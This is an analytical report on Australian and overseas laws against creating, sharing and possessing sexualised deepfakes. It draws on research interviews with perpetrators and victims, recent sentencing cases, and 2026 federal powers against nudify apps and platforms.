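New South Wales has the broadest of the new laws. The *Crimes Amendment (Intimate Image and Audio Material) Act 2025* received assent on 23 September 2025, and the NSW Department of Communities and Justice says it applies to conduct from 16 February 2026. The offence in its new section 91PA covers intentionally altering an image or recording of someone so that it becomes intimate material. It also covers intentionally creating intimate material of a "simulated person", meaning a digitally generated figure that is presented as a real, identifiable person or resembles one so closely that someone who knew them would think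 it genuine. In both cases, prosecutors must prove that the real person did not consent, and that the accused knew this or was reckless about it. Clough had wanted the federal offence to make the absence of consent a separate element in the same way.

The law addresses several of Flynn's other points. It makes it a crime to threaten to create or alter intimate material if the person making the threat intends the victim to fear that it will be carried out. The threat need not involve a phone or computer. The state's Crimes Act also treats a threat to distribute an image as a threat whether or not the image exists, so the law now covers both versions of the conduct she described. The state's definition of consent, based on free and voluntary agreement, now applies to creation and alteration. The Director of Public Prosecutions must approve any section 91PA prosecution of a person under 16.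 Unlike the federal Act, the section does not explicitly state that giving no thought to consent counts as recklessness.

The New South Wales definition of intimate material may exclude some deepfakes because it requires "circumstances in which a reasonable person would reasonably expect to be afforded privacy". Federal prosecutors had argued that a similar test excluded many deepfakes, and the federal parliament dropped it for that reason. A New South Wales court will probably not read the test so narrowly, because the same definition expressly lists altered and simulated images, and the new offence would achieve little if it didn't cover ordinary nudified photographs. But the old federal definition also had words meant to cover doctored images, and prosecutors still doubted that it covered many deepfakes. The minister must review the amendments after a year and report to parliament within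 18 months, and the review could check whether the privacy test has caused problems.

The NSW Government said it wanted to bring the state into line with other jurisdictions that had criminalised production. In South Australia, Attorney-General Kyam Maher introduced a government bill in October 2024. In his speech (Parliament of South Australia, *Summary Offences (Artificially Generated Content) Amendment Bill*, 2024), he credited the work of two state politicians, Connie Bonaros, who had her own bill, and Michael Brown, who chaired a parliamentary committee on AI. Neither explanation mentions Flynn, so the overlap with her recommendations does not show that she influenced these laws.

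South Australia eventually passed a differently titled law on 14 May 2025, according to the Department of Social Services' *Summary Offences (Humiliating, Degrading and Invasive Depictions) Amendment Act 2025*, and the offences began on 3 November. Creating an "invasive" depiction, which includes nudity and sexual acts, carries up to two years in prison, or four if the simulated person is presented as a real person under 17. The accused has a defence if they prove that every real person depicted consented in writing. Consent does not count if it comes from someone under 17 or with a cognitive impairment, or if the accused obtained it by duress or deception. Flynn wanted a statement of what consent is and isn't, and this comes close, although it puts the burden of proof on the accused.

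The larger problem is what counts as a deepfake. South Australia's *Summary Offences (Humiliating, Degrading or Invasive Depictions) Amendment Act 2025* covers content generated wholly by AI or created solely with digital technology. It excludes content that "consists of or incorporates an image" already covered by the state's older offences. Maher explained that those offences already made it unlawful to distribute an edited image of a real person. He described them as dealing with distribution, so they are poorly suited to private creation.

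Suppose a man in Adelaide runs a colleague's profile photograph through a nudify app and shows nobody the result. If the app replaces only her clothes and keeps her face and the background, the picture seems to incorporate a real image, which would take it outside the new creation offence. The offence applies if the app instead generates a completely new picture that looks like her. A court might close this gap by treating any AI output as wholly generated, but as written, the law may not cover one of the main ways of making these images.

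In other respects it goes further than New South Wales, because it also criminalises creating a "humiliating or degrading" depiction with no sexual content, such as a realistic fake of someone being beaten. The exception for works of artistic merit covers only distribution, so an artist or satirist who makes such a work without written consent appears to commit an offence, even though exhibiting it would not be one. The new threat offence is narrower, covering threats to distribute a depiction but not threats to create one. The maximum penalty is one year for a depiction of an adult. The threat can be implicit, which may help in coercive relationships where the abuser never has to say what he will do.

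On 12 April 2026, Queensland's government announced a proposed creation offence of its own, with a maximum penalty of three years. Queensland Government's *Crisafulli Government to criminalise AI ‘deepfake’ abuse* (2026) says the offence will cover both altered and wholly generated images, and it names nudify apps, which would avoid South Australia's difficulty. The government had yet to consult on the legislation when it made the announcement.

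Elsewhere, the law on creating deepfakes is much as Flynn and her co-authors described it in 2024. Western Australia's Criminal Code has offences that expressly cover distributing deepfake pornography, according to Stevens in *Deepfakes and intimate image abuse*, a law firm's guide last reviewed in April 2026. The Northern Territory told the Senate committee that its offences covered "capturing" intimate material and showing or supplying it. It is doubtful that "capturing", which suggests a camera, includes generating a picture with software. In Tasmania, the federal Act has at least made sharing a specific crime.

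This is some way from the harmonised offences in Recommendation 2. Even the three states with creation offences have different rules on which images count and who has to prove consent. England and Wales now have a creation offence too, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. It applies to anyone who deliberately makes an intimate image of a person who has not consented, unless the maker reasonably believes that the person has. A person who honestly but unreasonably assumed consent can therefore be guilty. The offence also covers asking someone else to make the image, as people do when they commission deepfakes online. As Bailie notes, only magistrates' courts can try it, so on paper it is less serious than the Australian offences.

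### Possession and viewing

None of the new Australian laws makes it a crime simply to possess or look at a sexualised deepfake of an adult, although Flynn and her co-authors wanted the law on possession to change too. South Australian courts can order the forfeiture of seized material and equipment, and New South Wales courts can order an offender to take steps such as deleting the images, but both powers depend on a conviction for another offence.

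Some countries have gone further. In South Korea, possessing, buying, saving or watching sexually explicit deepfakes carries up to three years in prison. In the Netherlands, possessing a sexual image made without the person's knowledge or consent carries up to one year. Florida's offence is narrower and requires intent to promote the material maliciously.

A possession offence would help when police find an image on a phone but cannot prove who made it. It would also discourage people from collecting and trading such material. But people can receive these images without asking for them. If a man posts a fake nude in a group chat and the phones of 20 members save it automatically, a badly drafted law could make all of them offenders, including a friend who keeps the picture to show the victim or the police. Clough's proposed accessing offence would reduce this problem if it required a deliberate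 act, such as searching for or opening material that the person knew to be non-consensual. Viewers often cannot tell whether the person in a picture consented, or even whether the picture is fake, so the choice of mental element would matter even more for them than for makers, who know what they have done.

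## Why Flynn says criminal law is not enough: evidence from 2024 to 2026

Flynn wanted more criminal offences than the Act contains, but she also asked the Senate committee to consider the companies behind the technology as well as offenders. In evidence quoted by the Parliament of Australia, she said providers, platforms and developers should be "answerable to community standards" and should remove apps that promote criminally harmful behaviour. She saw "no place" for nudify apps to advertise freely on social media, and suggested finding ways to control which websites people in Australia could reach.

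Flynn and her co-authors recommended a longer list of measures in an April 2024 Monash Lens article. They wanted developers to build protections into products before releasing them, an approach called "safety by design". They also wanted education campaigns, training for the people who investigate this abuse, technical tools to disrupt it, and international cooperation.

Some witnesses went further. Sexual Assault Services Victoria wanted to criminalise companies that own or sell nudify apps, and Noelle Martin and Rachael Burgin supported penalties for companies that profit from the abuse. Daniel Principe, who runs workshops for boys, said that until very recently nudify apps had been on the app store, rated for ages four and above.

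Google said it already removed duplicates of a reported image from its search results and demoted sites that attracted many removals. TikTok said it already required labels on realistic AI-generated content. Most of these measures apply once an image exists, whereas Flynn's recommendations on apps and advertising apply earlier, when someone looks for a tool to make one.

Most witnesses wanted education alongside the law. But Burgin thought Australia's existing prevention work was failing and asked for "more than signs at bus stops". Graham Catt, of Independent Schools Australia, said prosecution is what is left when prevention has failed.

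### What perpetrators and victims said

Flynn had made most of these recommendations before she had much direct evidence from perpetrators. In June 2024, a month before the hearing, she, Powell and a research assistant interviewed 10 perpetrators and 15 victims in Australia by Zoom audio. Flynn and her colleagues published the results in September 2025, in what they believed was the first peer-reviewed study to interview both groups about sexualised deepfakes.

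A recruitment company invited people on its database. Of the 33 who said they qualified, 25 agreed to take part, and each received a small payment. The interviews lasted 48 minutes on average. The perpetrators were eight men and two women aged 22 to 53, with an average age of about 37. The victims were 11 women and four men.

All 10 perpetrators had both made and shared sexualised deepfakes, and seven had also abused real images. They usually sent the fakes through private messages or group chats, to the victim, the victim's friends and family, or their own friends. Nine of the victims reported that someone had created an image of them, and eight that someone had shared one. Eight reported threats to create an image, and seven reported threats to share one.

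Flynn and her colleagues identified four motives: money, curiosity, a wish to cause harm and peer approval. Only victims mentioned money. Four of them described something like sextortion, in which someone they had met online threatened to circulate fakes unless they paid. The wish to cause harm came up after break-ups or romantic rejection. One man, whom the researchers call Jesse, sent fakes of a former partner to workplace WhatsApp groups and to another group that included her adult daughter.

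Friends approved of real and fake images for different reasons. Another man, Louis, said his friends had treated real pictures of women as trophies, but admired his skill in making the fakes and asked how he had done it. Nobody told him to stop. A third, Luca, made sexual images and videos of male friends for bucks' parties and had some images printed on T-shirts. Flynn's bucks party example at the Senate hearing may well have come from this interview.

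The tools took little skill to find or use. Luca said he "literally Googled it", found a website and put a picture in. Malik was surprised by how simple it was and found that "quite scary". Several perpetrators, especially those aged 35 and over, who had grown up without such tools, said they had wanted to see what the technology could do.

The paper explains how perpetrators justified their actions using "techniques of neutralisation", a 1957 theory by the criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza about the reasons people give themselves for breaking rules they otherwise accept. Some perpetrators denied that they had hurt anyone. Idris thought deepfakes were harmful if made maliciously, but not if they were clearly a joke. Others blamed the victim. Eugene, who had put fakes of his former partner on dating apps, said the man had cheated on him and deserved it. Deon belonged to an online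 group in which up to 20 people edited and circulated images from a woman's OnlyFans account. Most of them considered her "fair game" because she had put the originals online herself. Perpetrators also blamed AI for making the images so easy to produce.

Some victims played down the abuse too, often by comparing it with physical violence. That may have helped them cope, but it also made them less likely to go to the police. Three had tried to report it, and the police took no action. One said the police advised her to change her phone number, and another said officers told her to "just delete the photo". These accounts are the study's most direct evidence for Flynn's recommendation to train investigators.

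None of the perpetrators had faced legal consequences. The closest any of them came was a former partner's unfulfilled threat to go to the police. Every state and territory except Tasmania already had a law against sharing sexualised deepfakes. Unless most of the incidents took place before those laws or in Tasmania, the problem was that nobody enforced them, which a new federal offence alone would not fix.

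### From the interviews to regulating the tools

Flynn and her colleagues argue that because anyone can find these tools through a search engine or buy them as an app, people with no technical skill can make a convincing fake. This draws in people who had no particular plan to hurt anyone, because they are curious about the tool and their friends reward them for the result. They tend not to regard what they did as abuse, and they see few signs that anyone gets punished for it. A criminal penalty has little effect on someone who thinks the law is meant for other people, so Flynn and her colleagues want to intervene earlier, when the person is searching for a tool or seeing an advertisement for one.

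In Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers*, Flynn added that face-swapping tools, which most people see as harmless fun, help normalise making deepfakes and can weaken deterrence.

The paper suggests several measures:

- Search engines could show a warning when someone looks for this material.
- Platforms could have to remove apps that facilitate the abuse.
- Governments could restrict the tools' advertising, and cooperate across borders because one country can't easily control a tool that operates from another.
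- Pornography websites could screen uploads for deepfakes.

The authors also want education that addresses curiosity and peer approval, and they see merit in criminalising creation, threats and possession. Flynn told Monash University that tighter regulation of the tools and education about the harms were a necessary starting point.

The interviews are good evidence for the first part of this argument, that the tools are easy to use and that friends reward people for using them. They offer much less evidence that restricting the tools would reduce abuse. The study didn't include anyone who had considered making a deepfake and given up because it was too much trouble. The authors acknowledge that curiosity was rarely the only motive, and a man set on revenge will probably keep looking if the first website is blocked. The case for restricting advertising is weaker still. The perpetrators quoted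 describe searching, using apps or relying on a friend's subscriptions, and the authors call for more research on whom the advertisements target.

The study's 25 participants were not a representative sample, so it can identify motives but can't show how common they are. People who had been through the courts may also have been less willing to volunteer, so the fact that none of 10 perpetrators faced legal consequences doesn't show how likely perpetrators are to get caught. Because the interviews took place about three months before the Act commenced, they can't show whether it deters anyone.

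Other research suggests that people besides perpetrators make the same excuses. Flynn and her colleagues cite a 2024 US survey by Natalie Brigham and colleagues, in which most respondents considered creating a sexualised deepfake unacceptable but were more accepting of searching for or viewing one. Those who found creation acceptable most often said that it did little harm. This supports the emphasis on education, since people who accept viewing these images provide an audience for those who make them.

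### The first sentence under the Act

William Yeates, a law student from Adelaide, was 18 when he started making sexual images and videos of a teenager from photographs on her social media account. He added offensive captions and posted the material on X and another website. Mamamia's *'I was not yours to expose.'* (2026) reports that the offences took place between October 2024 and February 2025, and that Yeates was the first person prosecuted under the Act. The victim told the court that she first saw her graduation photo on a pornographic website.

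In April 2026 he pleaded guilty to two counts of the aggravated offence for people who create or alter the material they share. He also admitted two counts of using a carriage service to harass or offend and one of using it to make personal data available, according to The Queenslander's *‘Degrading’: deepfake porn offender spared time in jail* (2026). On 27 October, Judge Anne Barnett of the South Australian District Court sentenced him to two years and three months in prison, apparently for all five counts together. She suspended the whole term on condition that he enter a three-year, $500 good behaviour bond. He also had to pay the victim's medical expenses and forfeit his phone and laptop.

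The prosecutor had asked for "some actual custody" to deter others. Barnett called the offending particularly serious because the material could reach a very large audience and remain online indefinitely. But she took into account his age, guilty plea, remorse, treatment and lack of a criminal record, as well as diagnoses that included autism and compulsive sexual behaviour disorder. She considered his risk of reoffending low.

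According to the headline of International Business Times UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026), the judge found "no malicious motive". A sender's motive doesn't affect guilt under the Act, but it can affect the sentence. The Queenslander's account of the judge's remarks focuses more on the man's obsession with the victim, his irrational belief that they were in a relationship, and the online forums where he had encountered misogynistic views. The forums fit Flynn's argument about peers, although the men she interviewed mostly described approval from friends and private groups.

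The case shows that the Act covers the conduct that had worried prosecutors. Yeates made his fakes from ordinary photographs, including one from a school graduation, and federal prosecutors had read the old law as generally not treating such fakes as "private sexual material". The conviction did not test the harder parts of the Act, because he pleaded guilty and could not plausibly argue that the victim had consented. If he had kept the images to himself, neither the Act nor South Australia's later creation offence would have applied.

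Yeates's case shows very little about deterrence. He started offending within weeks of the Act's commencement, so the new law did not stop him, but it was too recent for this to be a good test. Nobody can count the people who decided against sharing an image because of the law. Even a longer sentence would have had a limited effect on people like those Flynn interviewed, who did not expect the police to become involved. For them, the number of complaints that lead to charges probably matters more than whether one man went to prison. Neither side appears to have appealed by early December 2026.

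### The Rotondo case

Antonio Rotondo was sentenced in a Brisbane case in the same year, but the Act could not apply to his offences. According to Information Age's *Deepfake creator jailed over sexualised images* (2026), police arrested him on the Gold Coast in October 2023, almost a year before the Act commenced. A jury found him guilty of 11 counts of stalking, five of distributing intimate images and one of distributing child exploitation material. Those charges correspond to offences in Queensland's Criminal Code, so state law almost certainly applied.

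Rotondo had altered photographs he found online of women and girls, including students at a private school and participants in Brisbane Fashion Week. He emailed some of the images to the school and put others on websites he ran. In early September 2026 the court sentenced him to two years in prison. He had already served that time while awaiting trial, but he remained in custody on other charges. His conviction supports the Law Council's point that state laws already covered much of the sharing of deepfakes.

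He also faced civil action. In late 2023 he admitted breaching a court order to stop publishing the images and was fined $25,000 for contempt. In 2025 the Federal Court ordered him to pay $343,500 in penalties in a case brought by the eSafety Commissioner. His breach of the court order shows how weak such orders are against someone determined to ignore them.

Rotondo told police that making deepfakes was "fun" and like having "X-ray vision glasses". The prosecutor said it was frightening how easy it was and how many programs there were. Both remarks resemble what Flynn heard in her interviews. But Rotondo also ran his own websites and kept publishing after a court had told him to stop, so a warning on a search page probably would not have changed his mind.

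### Nudify apps and platform duties

In 2026 the federal government adopted something close to Flynn's recommendation on tools. In September, McConvey (2026) reported in *Australia shifts online safety debate from age checks to platform accountability* on plans to let the eSafety Commissioner issue removal notices to nudification websites and apps. The government then introduced the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026, which would require online services to take proactive steps to prevent serious harm. According to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms*, the bill covered social media, games, apps and AI chatbots, and proposed penalties of up to A$109.2 million.

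Parliament had passed the legislation by 25 November (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). The new notice powers were in effect by early December. According to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*, the Commissioner can now order the removal or blocking of any app or website "predominantly designed or used" for making fake nudes. Platforms also face higher penalties for ignoring removal notices.

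Blocking notices closely match Flynn's suggestion to the Senate about controlling which websites people in Australia could reach. The duty to prevent harm resembles the safety by design that she and her co-authors asked for, and it may give social media companies a stronger reason to refuse advertisements for nudify apps. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) also lists link deletion notices among the Bill's main provisions. Under the Online Safety Act, such a notice can require a search engine to stop linking to certain material. If the Commissioner can use one against nudify sites, it would help stop people finding them through an ordinary search.

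How much the new powers achieve will depend on the words "predominantly designed or used". They cover a website that offers to undress anyone in a photograph, but probably not a general photo editor or image generator that a small share of its users abuse. Jesse told the researchers that he and a friend had used a regular app for manipulating photos and faces. For general tools, the broader duty to prevent harm will matter more. Notices also do little about software that someone has already downloaded, and operators can change names and addresses. The eSafety Commissioner told the 2024 inquiry that Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, had found that many nudify apps belonged to a network under one holding company, set up in a way that hid their purpose.

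Flynn's list also included technical disruption. Information Age reports that in late 2025 the Australian Federal Police announced a project with Monash University experts to sabotage the AI technology people use to make these images.

New survey results strengthen the case for prevention. The Queenslander's *AI technology concerns grow with new study into image abuse* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 7,000 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, led by Nicola Henry of RMIT University. One in 15 said they had experienced AI-generated image abuse, including threats, rising to nearly 8 per cent in Australia. Men reported it at more than twice the rate of women. Henry noted that some victims may never learn that an image of them exists. They can't complain to the police or ask for its removal, so only measures that stop the image from being made can help them. Google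 helped fund the research, but there is little sign that this softened Henry's conclusions, since she called for a duty on online services to prevent foreseeable harm.

### Objections from civil liberties and sex worker groups

The New South Wales Council for Civil Liberties and Scarlet Alliance agreed with Flynn that punishment was not enough, but they were much more critical of the 2024 Bill. They called it "a reactive policy which aims to punish offenders" and wanted a framework that would prevent the abuse and help victims. They also argued that existing federal, state and territory laws already dealt with the sharing of intimate images, whereas Flynn wanted the criminal law to cover more conduct.

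They saw benefits in regulating platforms, but warned that regulation "must not come at the cost of deplatforming or shadowbanning sex workers". Deplatforming means closing someone's account, and shadowbanning means making their posts harder to find without telling them. The concern is reasonable because a moderator or an automated system can recognise a naked body far more easily than it can tell whether the person consented. A company facing a penalty of many millions of dollars may decide it is safest to remove all sexual content, including material that adults made and posted willingly.

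The risk to sex workers varies between Flynn's recommendations. They have little reason to use a nudify app, so an order against one poses little risk to them, whereas screening every upload to a pornography site could delay or remove their lawful work. But sex workers can also be victims of deepfakes, and Deon's group excused what it did by saying that the woman had already sold sexual images of herself. Checking whether the person shown has agreed to the upload would protect someone in her position, if performers can prove their consent without giving up their privacy and can appeal when a platform makes a mistake.
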